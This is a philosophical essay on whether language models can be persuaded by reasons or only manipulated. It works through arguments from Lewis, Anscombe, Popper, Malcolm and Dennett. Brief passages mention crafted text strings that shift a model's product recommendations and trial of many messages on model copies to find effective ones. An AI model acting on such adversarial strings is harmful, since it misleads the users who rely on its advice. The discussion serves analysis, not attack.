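# Whether a computer program can be persuaded or only manipulated

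## The argument that a program can only be manipulated

To persuade someone is, roughly, to change what they think or do by giving them reasons. A computer program is a mechanism, meaning that physical or computational causes can explain every change in it without any mention of purposes or reasons. Some people infer that typing an argument into a program is just another way of manipulating it, much like editing its code. The usual reply is that human reasoning also runs on a physical mechanism, and people still persuade each other.

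The question had little practical interest before language models, because programs accepted only commands and data. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and often train further to follow instructions, reason and act. It accepts arguments in ordinary prose, and its answers often shift in response. Researchers now study how easily models are swayed, and some have looked for ways to help models tell good arguments from misleading ones, according to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models as tools for legal decisions. Whether this counts as persuasion depends on what reasons are and what it takes for something to respond to one.

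### Reasons, causes and a cancelled train

A travel assistant built on a language model might recommend the 3 pm train to a user who wants to reach another city by evening, then recommend the bus a minute later. The user may have shown it a notice that the operator had cancelled the train. An engineer may have altered the numbers stored inside the model so that it would recommend the bus. Or the user may have pasted in a string of characters that had no relevant meaning but happened to change the output in the same way. The recommendation on the screen is the same in each case.

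A reason is a consideration that counts for or against believing or doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes the core of this idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and distinguishes these "normative" reasons from motivating and explanatory reasons. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he acts. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful is an explanatory reason, because it explains the killing. He has no normative reason to kill her, because she has been faithful and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway.

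The cancellation is a normative reason for recommending the bus, meaning that it counts in favour of doing so, and it was one before anybody showed the assistant the notice. The altered numbers inside the model explain the new recommendation by causing it, but they don't count in favour of it. The engineer could just as easily have changed them to make the assistant recommend a train that wasn't running. In everyday life people assume that one fact can both favour an act and cause it.

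Acting for a reason means doing something because the reason favours it, so a person can do what a reason favours without acting for that reason. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone who glances at a stopped clock, reads 5 pm and leaves for an appointment. It happens to be 5 pm, but many philosophers would say that this fact did not guide the person, who just got lucky. The travel assistant can get lucky too, if the operator cancels the train and the engineer, who doesn't know this, alters the model the same afternoon. The assistant then gives good advice, but the cancellation played no part in it.

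Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions that are together sufficient for persuasion: one party brings another to adopt an attitude; it does so only by providing reasons for that attitude; the other adopts the attitude on the basis of recognising some of those reasons; and the persuader intends all of this. The user with the notice can easily provide a reason and have the right intention. It is doubtful whether the assistant adopts anything worth calling an attitude, and whether it does so by recognising a reason. In the argument that follows, persuasion is influence that engages the other's reasoning by giving it a consideration whose content and bearing change what it concludes or does. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats engaging people in persuasion as an essential way of recognising their rational agency, which may be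 why talk of persuading software sounds wrong to some people.

In the same argument, manipulation is influence that changes belief or behaviour without engaging reasoning. This doesn't quite match everyday use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews attempts to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, and finds that a strict reading excludes guilt trips and nagging, which don't stop the target from deliberating, while a loose reading includes dressing up for a job interview. The entry also describes "global manipulation", the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, which often comes up in debates about free will. It resembles what the engineer does to the travel assistant, but on a larger scale. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* argues that genuine reasons, presented so as to induce mistakes,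 can be persuasive and manipulative at once. Because one message can work in both ways, it is safer to apply the two words to routes of influence than to whole messages.

Theorists of causation also use "manipulate" to mean setting a variable to some value and observing what changes as a result, though "intervene on" is less confusing. Showing the assistant the notice is an intervention on its input, just as telling a friend about the cancellation is an intervention on what she hears. Neither fact settles whether the assistant or the friend responded by reasoning.

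### How a language model produces an answer

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic that depend on the model's weights, the billions of numerical settings that training has adjusted to make the model better at predicting the next token in text that people wrote. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program then picks the most likely token or draws at random from the more likely ones, a step that engineers call sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes the process in much the same terms and points out that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generate those steps in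 the same way. In the travel assistant, the notice and the meaningless string both enter as tokens and make "bus" more likely than "train", while the engineer changes the weights and leaves the tokens alone.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against persuading a program then goes as follows.

1. Physical or computational causes fully produce every change in a program's output.
2. If such causes fully produce a change, reasons do not produce it.
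3. Persuasion requires that reasons produce the change.
4. So nobody ever persuades a program.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. And if manipulation includes all influence that changes behaviour without engaging reasoning, it is the only kind of influence left.

Premise 1 is hard to contest. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats it as literally true that giving a model an input causes its output, and sets out to describe the mechanisms using formal causal models. The premise also holds when the output is sampled randomly, because the program calculates the probabilities and the random draw that selects the token is itself a step in the program. So the sceptic doesn't need to claim that programs are deterministic.

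Given the meaning of persuasion above, premise 3 is close to true by definition. Mitchell and Douglas support it less than one might expect, because they give sufficient conditions for persuasion and premise 3 states a necessary condition.

That leaves premise 2. It is appealing because someone with enough patience could trace the notice from tokens through weights to probabilities, and account for every number, without mentioning that a cancelled train can't take anyone anywhere. If that account has no gaps, the reason seems to play no part in the result. But the premise is a general claim about causes and reasons, so it applies to anything that physical causes fully govern, not just programs.

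These four steps are a reconstruction of the argument. People who deny that anyone can really persuade a chatbot seldom state a general premise about causes and reasons. The closest published views include only part of the argument, and the part differs from one view to another.

In *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, the web developer Bjarnason discusses a newspaper columnist who had tried to improve what chatbots wrote about him. Bjarnason observes that people use words to "convince" a chatbot, but he says that treating it as a thinking entity is a "category error" and that the numbers are what truly matter. He cites researchers who moved a product up a model's recommendations with a specially crafted text sequence, a real counterpart of the meaningless string. His view is very much in the spirit of the argument, but he bases it on these systems being statistical models of language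 and takes no position on whether something fully caused could respond to reasons.

Keshet does not hold premise 2 either. He denies that the outputs of language models are "guided by reasons", but his conclusion concerns moral responsibility, and he allows that a physical system could have the kind of meaning he says they lack.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches nearly the same conclusion through the philosophy of language. Experiments have found that models can, to a limited degree, monitor and report their own internal states. Fenoglio places these abilities "at the causal level" and holds that only the human in the conversation gives and asks for reasons. He argues that to undertake a commitment, a speaker must take part in a social practice where others can challenge what the speaker says and impose sanctions for it, and that clever behaviour alone does not make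 a system a participant. He leaves open whether future institutions could make an artificial system a participant, so he cannot be treating the fact that it is a mechanism as enough to exclude it.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) raises a related doubt. It describes models as projecting an imitation of a large part of human reasoning, more convincingly as they improve. This doubt is about what one kind of system does with language. It could be right even if premise 2 were false, and refuting it would not refute premise 2.

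### Consciousness, responsibility and wrongdoing

None of the argument's four steps mentions experience, though arguments about persuading programs often turn into arguments about whether programs are conscious. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) separates the two questions. She sets aside whether AI systems have any inner experience and asks only whether they can think and act in ways functionally similar to human thinking and acting. Someone who believes that responding to a reason requires consciousness would have to add that as a premise and defend it. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough to show that a program had been persuaded, since a conscious travel assistant could still switch to the bus because of a meaningless string.

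Moral responsibility is also a separate matter. In humans, the ability to reason and the ability to answer for one's conduct have gone together so regularly that people have had little reason to examine the link. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* raises the possibility that the two separate in language models, which can reason but whose responsibility remains an open question. Small children are a more familiar example. A parent can persuade a four-year-old to wear a raincoat by pointing at the rain, and nobody thinks this makes the child a fit target for serious blame.

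Calling an influence on a program manipulation doesn't settle whether it wrongs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is immoral, and the argument above concerns only the first. Although "manipulate" is usually an accusation when applied to people, an engineer who corrects a faulty weight manipulates the assistant in the neutral sense and may do nothing wrong. Mitchell and Douglas argue that persuasion, even when rational, can also be a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that something counts morally against it even if other considerations outweigh that.

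### Which premise to give up

Someone who thinks that the user with the notice did persuade the travel assistant has to reject a premise, most naturally premise 2. They can reply that the same change can have both a complete causal explanation and an explanation by reasons, because the two answer different questions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives this reply limited support. It argues that when people ask "why did you say that?", they usually don't want a trace of the activations that led to the words. They want reasons that, if true, would make the answer make sense. That seems right about what people are asking, but it doesn't yet show that the reasons a system offers had anything to do with its answer. The lucky assistant, asked why it recommended the bus, might give a good justification that played no part in the recommendation.

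Sekatskaya gives the reply a firmer basis. She is a functionalist, who holds that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is physically made of. On that view, causes can hardly exclude beliefs, since being a belief consists in playing a causal role. She is also a compatibilist, who thinks that rational control can exist in a causally determined system. She holds that current reasoning models already show a weak form of reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ.

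Another reply is to weaken premise 3. Machine-learning research often uses a very weak definition of persuasion. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), one model tries to talk another out of a true answer and into a false one, o\*. The persuader's score is P = E[1(listener's answer = o\*)], the expected share of cases in which the listener gives the false answer, and the listener's resistance is 1 − P. By that measure, models plainly can be persuaded. But a meaningless string that changed as many answers would get the same score. Because the measure doesn't distinguish the notice from such a string, a sceptic can accept the result and still hold that a program can only be manipulated.

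A more careful weakening still requires that the content of a consideration produce the change, but not that the system grasp the consideration as a reason. How much grasp of reasons persuasion requires is disputed even for living creatures. On an influential view, anyone who acts for a reason must see something in favor of the act. Critics point to animals and young children, who seem to act for reasons without the concepts needed to think of them as reasons. The weakening helps only if premise 2 is also rejected, because if complete physical causes leave no room for reasons, they leave no room for less demanding ones either.

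The remaining response is to accept the argument and apply it to people too. If physical causes fully produce what happens in a human brain, then by premise 2 nobody has ever persuaded a human being either, and the passenger who reads the notice and walks to the bus stop is only responding to ink. A sceptic can say this consistently, but loses the contrast between people and programs that made the argument interesting, and needs new words for the difference between showing a passenger a notice and slipping something into her coffee. A sceptic who wants to keep the contrast has to find something about people that exempts them from the argument.

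## Human reasoning is physically implemented too

If physical causes leave no room for persuasion in a program, they should leave none in a brain. This thought lies behind the usual reply to the argument against persuading programs. The reply asks for people and programs to get the same treatment, so "parity reply" is a convenient name for it. It starts from three claims:

- If physical causes fully produce a change of mind, nobody brought that change about by persuasion.
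- Physical causes fully produce every change of mind in a human being.
- People sometimes persuade each other.

Three claims can't all be true: the brain is a physical system, people are sometimes persuaded, and physical causes rule out persuasion. Someone who gives the parity reply is more confident in the first two than in any theory about causes and reasons, so they reject the third.

An opponent can deny that human thinking is wholly physical, or accept that nobody has ever persuaded anybody. A sceptic about programs may instead say that physical causation is not the problem, and that programs lack something else, such as understanding. That could well be right, but it abandons premise 2 of the original argument, the claim that reasons do not produce a change if physical causes fully produce it. The sceptic would then be arguing from a particular fact about programs rather than from mechanism.

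The parity reply does not show where the original argument goes wrong. The natural choice is to reject premise 2. One could instead keep premise 2 and reject premise 3, by holding that persuasion happens without reasons producing anything, but then it is hard to say how persuading someone differs from giving them reasons and having them change their mind by coincidence.

### Lewis's argument from reason

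C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, took a version of the same three claims, about reasoning instead of persuasion, and argued in the opposite direction. He was certain that people reason, and he thought they could not if natural causes fully explained their thoughts. So he concluded that human reasoning is not wholly natural, and used this to argue against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is.

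Lewis first made the argument at length in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947). The philosopher Victor Reppert, who has defended it for decades, sets out its steps in *The Argument from Reason and Lewis's Post-Anscombe Revision* (2006). The first step is that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. The second is that if naturalism is true, irrational causes can explain every belief. It follows that if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true. *Naturalism and Self-Defeat* (Nathan, 1997) quotes Lewis's remark that such a theory "would be a proof that there are no such things as proofs". The first step is very close to premise 2 of the argument about programs.

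In February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a paper against this chapter to the Socratic Club in Oxford, with Lewis in the audience. She thought Lewis had attacked naturalism badly, but she was not defending it. Wayfarer, a contributor to an online philosophy forum who quotes from the paper, notes that she saw no sufficiently good reason to maintain it.

She objected partly to the word "irrational". Irrational causes of belief include passion, self-interest and party loyalty, and anyone who learns that one of these produced a belief has some reason to distrust it. The firing of nerve cells is merely non-rational. It occurs in good and bad thinking alike, so learning that it happened gives no special reason for doubt. She also objected to the word "valid". People give that word its meaning by telling valid inferences from invalid ones, and they can still do so if naturalism is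 true.

Her deeper objection was that asking what caused a belief is different from asking what grounds there are for it. Suppose a passenger reads the notice about the cancelled train and a friend asks why she thinks it isn't running. A physiologist could describe the light reaching her eyes and what followed in her brain. The friend, who wants to know whether to head for the bus stop, would rather hear about the notice. Anscombe accused Lewis of treating "the explanation" as a single thing that, once given, leaves nothing more to explain. In her view, if a man has good reasons for what he thinks, and they are genuinely his reasons, his thought is rational whatever anyone says about its causes.

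A lot depends on what "genuinely" means. A man may hold an opinion out of vanity and still be able to give excellent reasons for it. To distinguish him from someone who holds it for those reasons, we apparently have to say something about what caused the opinion, which raises the causal question again.

Lewis conceded part of this at once and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) compares the two versions. Lewis kept the first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. He had already admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant and that "veridical", or truth-telling, would have been better. In the new chapter he dropped "irrational" and occasionally wrote "non-rational" instead. Smilde thinks Lewis kept his position and used Anscombe's criticism to improve his case for it.

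The new chapter, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism* (1960), distinguishes two senses of "because". The word can give a cause, as when we say Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday, or a ground for belief, as when we say he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet. Lewis then asks what grounds have to do with whether a belief occurs, since a belief is an event and every event in nature has causes. He first tries the idea that one thought causes another by being a ground for it. But people fail to draw most of the conclusions that follow from what they think, so he amends this to say that one thought causes another by "being seen to be" a ground for it. He holds that what is known must itself determine this kind of seeing. If naturalists can explain all of our thinking without it, he says, they have in effect denied that anyone reasons. He also argues that natural selection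 could not produce it, because selection only improves our responses to the world, and a better response is still not an insight. Nobody could persuade anybody if none of our beliefs were based on reasoning, and van Inwagen (2011), in *C. S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism*, describes the chapter as an attempt to show that naturalism implies that none of them is.

Lewis supports his view with a comparison to hearing. A ringing in the ears isn't hearing if a bad cold fully explains it. But when someone hears a bell, physical causes also explain the whole episode, from the bell through the air and the eardrum to the brain. Both have physical causes, but only hearing the bell has an outside sound among them. In the same way, a complete physical history of the passenger's belief would include the operator cancelling the train. Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, similarly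 notes that the tree in his backyard sometimes causes him to think there is a tree there, and nobody objects that the tree isn't rational. He adds that changing "irrational" to "non-rational" does not rescue Lewis's argument.

Logic is a harder case than hearing a bell, because the fact that one statement follows from another cannot reach the ear as a sound does. Anscombe thought the 1960 version of Lewis's argument was better than the original, and in 1981 she wrote that nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief connect with its occurrence. The question is a good one, but the lack of an answer is weak evidence that people have a non-physical faculty.

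J. R. Lucas tried to set minds apart from machines without appealing to theology. His paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which he read in Oxford in 1959, relied on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic has a sentence it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mind can nevertheless see that the sentence is true. The standard objection is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, which for a complicated machine they usually don't. Even if Lucas were right about what machines can't prove, it wouldn't follow that they can't be persuaded, since many people who can't follow Gödel's theorem can still be persuaded of things.

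### Haldane and the computing machine

Lewis had borrowed part of his case from J. B. S. Haldane, a biologist and atheist. In 1927 Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he had no reason to suppose his beliefs were true. He added, "They may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically." He retracted this in a 1954 article, "I Repent an Error".

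Haldane probably became a materialist for reasons other than computers and later found in them an answer to his old argument. *Why I am a Materialist* (1940), the article in which he announced his conversion, came much earlier than his retraction of that argument and doesn't mention computers. In it he recalls wondering what guarantee he had that his thoughts were logical if they depended on chemical processes in his brain. He says that books by Engels and Lenin solved his difficulties, with help from fifteen years of scientific progress, but as Reppert notes, he did not then rebut his own earlier argument. The evidence that computers changed his mind comes from Reppert's *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), which reports the retraction through a summary by Benjamin Fain. The summary says that computers obey the laws of physics and also act in full accordance with logic, and that the brain can be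 compared to a computer. It is second-hand, and its wording is close to an answer given by somebody else. Haldane had, however, thought about computing machines before 1954, since *A Banned Broadcast* (1946), a collection of his essays, includes "Machines that Think".

In *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, the philosopher Karl Popper, who was not a materialist, discusses Haldane's 1932 statement that if materialism is true, his own opinions are "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". Popper says that a computing machine refutes this as it stands, because the laws of physics may determine everything the machine does while it still works in full accordance with logic.

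Popper's example shows that a physical system can reliably get from premises to what follows from them. But a machine could conform to logic without doing anything because a reason favours it, just as the man with the stopped clock can leave on time, so the example does not answer Lewis's 1960 question. Popper also thought that a revised version of Haldane's argument succeeds. When a computer makes a logical mistake, it falls short of a standard, and he held that such standards are abstract and do not belong to any physical thing. He concluded that materialism might be true, but that materialists are not entitled to claim the support of rational argument. If he is right, materialists have a problem about what logical standards are, but the problem is the same whether a brain or a computer makes the mistake.

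### Whether a computer's rationality is borrowed

Defenders of Lewis answer the example of computers with an argument that would separate people from programs. *The Argument from Reason* (Reppert, 1998) quotes the philosopher William Hasker, who says that a computer merely extends the rationality of its designers and users. Hasker compares it to a television set, which nobody regards as an independent source of news.

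Reppert builds on this by distinguishing two ways in which a physical description and a higher-level description can both be true. Bricks in the right positions must form a wall, whatever anyone thinks, but a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. Reppert says computers are like the banknote. In *The computer objection* (2007), he imagines a world without chess, where two computers appear by magic in the Gobi desert and go through the physical states of a past match between two chess programs. He says they wouldn't be playing chess, because nobody would be around to make those states count as a game.

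The comparison with television is weak because a television shows what people in a studio have already produced. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked out moves that nobody on its team had chosen in advance, and none of its programmers could play as well as Kasparov. They gave it the ability to find good moves, which is more like teaching a student. Popper has an imaginary materialist argue similarly that natural selection shaped our brains and that a teacher then works on them "somewhat like a designer who works on a computer". A student who owes all her arithmetic to a teacher still does the sum herself, and the teacher can still point out a mistake in it. So even if a program's rationality is borrowed, that doesn't show that it can't be persuaded.

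The idea of borrowing is also harder to apply to language models than to Deep Blue. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model answers. Training on text produced them, so anything the model borrows comes mostly from the people who wrote that text. But people also learn how to argue by listening to and reading others.

The desert example is better. Calling a pattern of voltages "chess" does seem to depend on there being such a game, but much of what happens in the desert doesn't depend on convention. If one machine had produced a different move, the other would have answered differently, in a way that suited the new position. Reppert himself insists that conventions can't cause anything, just as a baseball's having come from a famous game has no effect on whether it breaks a window. By the same standard, something in the travel assistant's structure must make it switch to the bus, and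 that structure would work the same way whatever people called it.

The machine's states might still mean nothing to the machine. *The Argument from Reason* (2011), a blog post criticising Reppert, replies that an inference can be good because of its form alone. Anyone told that every flomb is a bloop and every bloop is a shimb can conclude that every flomb is a shimb, even though the words are nonsense. That is true, but it helps less with persuasion, where the content of a reason matters. The cancellation is a reason to take the bus because of what a cancelled train is, and a system that treated "cancelled" like "flomb" would have a weak claim to be responding to that reason.

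Reppert fairly objects that offering Deep Blue as proof that physical things can reason begs the question, since its programmers may not be wholly physical. But he can't use his account of computers as evidence that human reasoning is special, because in reaching it he assumes that the programmers' rationality, unlike the computer's, is not borrowed.

### Accepting the conclusion for people too

If physical causes rule out persuasion, and people are wholly physical, then nobody has ever persuaded anybody. This is awkward to argue for. Reppert imagines trying to convince a reader that argument never persuades anyone, and points out that succeeding would prove him wrong. Popper traces this kind of objection back to Epicurus, who said that a man who thinks everything happens of necessity can't criticise anyone for disagreeing, since the disagreement happened of necessity too. Norman Malcolm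 later argued that nobody can coherently assert that people are mechanisms.

The view that persuasion never happens could be true even though it is awkward to argue for. "Nobody in this house is awake" is true on many nights, although anyone who says it aloud in the house makes it false. If persuasion never happens, people who believe this can't persuade others to agree, but they might go on producing sentences and watching what other people came to believe.

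Lewis discusses a milder position, on which people stop claiming that their reasoning reaches truth and say only that it is useful for setting bones and building bridges. He answers that they must then give up naturalism too, since it is a theory that goes far beyond anything practice requires. Someone who only wanted to say that arguments are useful tools might be willing to give up naturalism.

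Either way, hardly anything changes in practice. A hospital still needs to know whether a patient agreed to an operation after hearing the risks or after a nurse gave him a sedative. A doctor who has given up the word "persuade" could say that the patient's decision depended on what he learned about the operation in the first case but not in the second. She can then ask whether the same difference exists between showing the travel assistant a notice and pasting in a meaningless string. So the distinction between persuading and manipulating remains under other names, and nothing in the view limits it to people.

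### Differences between brains and programs

Brains consist of living cells and computers mostly of silicon, but this difference doesn't by itself explain why people would be open to persuasion and programs wouldn't. Popper points out that two computers can differ physically to any degree and still follow the same standards of logic, while a tiny physical difference between two others can make one of them go wrong. The same language model can also run on different makes of chip.

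Reppert is suspicious of this freedom because he thinks that if anything could play a role, the role must be a matter of convention, as when chess players use a carrot to replace a lost pawn. But the carrot works only because the players do all the moving. The parts of a chess program have to change one another in the right order, which carrots can't do on their own. Reppert's example of a duck's webbed foot is more helpful. A vet could replace damaged webbing with a material that has a different molecular structure, but not with steel, because the duck couldn't swim properly. Material matters when it stops a thing from doing its job. So anyone who thinks that silicon makes persuasion impossible needs to explain what cells do that chips can't, as John Searle tried to do for understanding.

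Randomness doesn't distinguish people from programs either, though people complain both that programs are too rigid to reason and that they merely roll dice. It would be odd if a language model that nobody could persuade became persuadable when it switched from choosing the most likely token to drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose that the notice raises the chance of the assistant recommending the bus from 10% to 95%. The notice has its effect by shifting those odds, and the draw that follows adds only luck. Chance in the brain would not help people either. Epicurus seems to have wanted his atoms to swerve so that not everything would happen of necessity, but a belief caused by a random swerve is no better grounded than one caused by necessity. Lewis mentions the randomness of modern physics but says that he will base no argument on it.

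Programs are also digital, meaning that they use separate numerical values and run in separate steps. Brains are partly like this, since a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, but the timing of the firing and the concentrations of chemicals vary smoothly. Haldane mentions that a touch nerve sends impulses more often as the pressure on the skin increases. A digital system can represent such quantities to any precision short of perfect. The difference would matter to persuasion only if a person's grasp of a reason depended on variations too fine for any digital system to capture, and it is hard to see why it would. Much careful human reasoning, such as long division or a written proof, proceeds in separate steps with a small set of symbols.

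The most important practical difference seems to be access. Engineers can read, copy and change every parameter of a language model. Nobody can do this with a brain, though the difference is one of degree. Haldane, for example, describes placing an electrode on the part of a cat's brain that handles sound, amplifying the current and playing it through a loudspeaker, so that people in the room hear what the cat is hearing.

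Someone who can read a system may be able to predict what it will conclude. Anscombe allowed that, if the naturalists were right and had enough data, they could predict what any man was going to say and conclude. This doesn't conflict with his having reasons for his conclusions. A teacher can predict that a good student will answer 12 when asked for 7 plus 5 because the student can add.

Copying makes a bigger practical difference. Someone who wants to shift the travel assistant's recommendation can try ten thousand messages on ten thousand identical copies, then send the most effective one to the real assistant. No lawyer can do that with a juror. Such testing makes it much easier to find strings that work without being reasons, so people who rely on a program should worry more about manipulation. But it isn't evidence that every message works that way. Copies are just as useful to a researcher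 testing whether the assistant would have kept recommending the train if the notice had been about a different train.

Engineers can edit a program instead of persuading it, an option they don't have with people. An engineer who can make the assistant recommend the bus by changing some numbers may see no point in showing it the notice. But if surgeons learned to alter a person's beliefs one at a time, a woman who had changed her mind last week after talking with her sister would still have done so because of what her sister said.

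None of these differences restores the objection from mechanism. But the parity reply only removes that objection, and gives no reason to think that any particular program can be persuaded. A liver can't be persuaded, even though it is a physical mechanism inside a person who can be. If people are wholly physical, then some physical systems respond to reasons, and a language model may or may not be one of them. The travel assistant that switches to the bus after reading the notice might be responding to the cancellation, or only to the word "cancelled" appearing near the word "train". In the second case, it would recommend the bus just as firmly after a notice saying that the operator had not cancelled the train.

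## Whether a mechanistic explanation displaces an explanation by reasons

The parity reply gives people a motive to reject premise 2, the claim that reasons do not produce a change if physical causes fully produce it, but it doesn't explain why the premise seemed plausible. It seemed plausible partly because finding a physical cause sometimes does show that a person had no reason for what they did.

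In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a man who seems normal except that he cannot, or will not, say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred. A layman thinks the man has bet somebody that he can go a year without saying it. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain and establishes that it causes the gap in his vocabulary. This rules out both of the other explanations, because it shows that the man had no reason, conscious or unconscious, for avoiding the word.

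The displacement thesis generalises from cases like this to the claim that a complete mechanistic explanation of behaviour makes any explanation by reasons false or redundant. If the thesis is true, premise 2 holds. Dennett thinks the thesis is false, and that examples like the lesion make it look plausible by drawing attention to the wrong features.

The lesion would have stopped the man from saying the word whatever he felt about his father or had bet. He couldn't have said it even if someone had offered him a thousand pounds. If the neurosurgeon had instead found the processes by which the man remembers his bet, notices the word coming and stops himself, that explanation would be just as mechanical, but the layman could welcome it as an account of how the man keeps to his bet.

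Like Anscombe, Dennett thinks that explanations by reasons and explanations by causes answer different questions. A man's belief that a gun is loaded might give him a heart attack, or it might make him throw himself to the floor. The belief has an effect in both cases, but only the dive is a sensible thing to do given that belief. Dennett calls an explanation "intentional" if it shows that behaviour is reasonable given the person's beliefs and desires. A physiologist who explains the dive doesn't try to show this, but doesn't deny that the dive was reasonable either.

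### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968) argues in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* that a mechanistic explanation displaces an explanation by reasons. He imagines a future theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every movement of the human body, except those caused by an outside force, such as somebody pushing your arm up. The theory would cover hailing a taxi and writing an essay. Its laws would mention neural states and movements but never desires, purposes or intentions.

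In Malcolm's main example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder because he wants it back. This everyday explanation relies on a principle: anyone who wants something, and thinks doing B is necessary for getting it, does B if nothing interferes. The neural explanation would rely on a law that any organism with a certain structure makes movement m whenever its nervous system is in state q. Experiments could show that this law is false, but Malcolm thinks no experiment could refute the principle. If a man knew a ladder was there, had no fear of heights and had no other objection to climbing, but stayed on the ground, he wouldn't really be trying to get his hat back.

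Malcolm concludes that neural laws can't be more basic than the principle that links aiming at something with acting. He contrasts this principle with a regularity about hunger. Suppose people always get hungry after a certain time without food, and scientists discover that this happens only because cells starve. They could then say when the regularity would fail. No one could make a similar discovery about the principle, because it can't fail. A neural theory couldn't refute the principle either. At most, it could show that the principle applies to nothing, because nobody has desires or intentions.

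He argues that a complete theory would show exactly that:

1. The theory gives sufficient causes for every movement the man makes on the ladder.
2. So he would have made the same movements even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. If wanting the hat explained the movements, he would not have made them without wanting it.
4. So wanting the hat does not explain them.

The same would go for every movement anybody makes. Malcolm thinks it makes no sense to credit a creature with desires that never affect its behaviour, so he concludes that if the theory were true, nobody would have desires. He gives the example of a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electrical device, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. We'd have to say that the man didn't open it. If a complete neural theory were true, he thinks, we couldn't even say that the man moved his own hand.

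Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The theory predicts what happens when a brain is in a given state, but it doesn't imply that the man's brain would have been in that state if he had not wanted his hat. If the hat had stayed on his head, different light would have reached his eyes, and he would presumably have stayed on the ground. The door is a bad comparison because the hidden device would have opened it whether or not anyone touched the knob.

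Malcolm discusses the view that the man's intention is a state of his brain, and rejects it because he thinks it is meaningless to look for an intention's location. But the objection to step 2 needs only the weaker claim that a man who didn't want his hat would have had a different brain state. Whether his wanting the hat causes anything, if his brain state already causes his movements, is the problem of causal exclusion. The two explanations could both be true even if that problem is unsolved.

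A later example has the same fault. A boy runs after a ball, and a neurologist explains every step without mentioning where the ball is. Malcolm then adds what he presents as a worse case, in which a technician controls the boy's legs by altering his nervous system. The cases are very different because the first boy would have gone left if the ball had rolled left, while the second would have gone wherever the technician sent him. Malcolm's point that the same processes might occur inside both boys doesn't remove this difference. An engineer could likewise copy into the travel assistant the numbers that reading the notice would have produced, and the notice would still have played no part.

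After arguing that mechanism rules out intentions, Malcolm asks whether anyone can assert it. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, and anyone who asserts mechanism provides a counterexample to it. He allows that the doctrine, like "I am unconscious", doesn't contradict itself. But a doctor can truly say that a patient is unconscious, whereas nobody can say that mechanism is true without absurdity unless they exempt themselves from it, which leaves them in a kind of solipsism. Like the early Haldane, he adds that mechanism would leave nobody with rational grounds for asserting it. *Actions, brain-processes, and determinism* (1968) makes the related point that a mechanistic inventory might list every object and still leave out language as language, including the act of giving the inventory.

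This paradox doesn't separately support displacement, because it arises only if a complete neural explanation removes intentions. If step 2 fails, a neurologist can intend to assert that her own brain is a mechanism, and can have good grounds for doing so. In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he hasn't proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and hopes that his paper will provoke a convincing defence of the view that they are compatible.

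### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett's reply starts from how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. One way, which he calls the physical stance, is to trace the electricity through the circuits using the laws of physics. This would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious for a whole game. A person who knows the program can instead take the design stance and work out what the machine will do if it functions as its designers intended. An opponent usually takes the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. She asks what move would be best, given the position and the aim of winning, and expects the computer to make it.

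Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, says that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. A person can move between stances without inconsistency, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. The physical stance is most useful when something has broken, and Dennett thinks this partly explains the appeal of the view that mechanistic explanations displace explanations by reasons. People mostly meet physical explanations of behaviour where rationality has failed, so they come to associate such explanations with failures of rationality.

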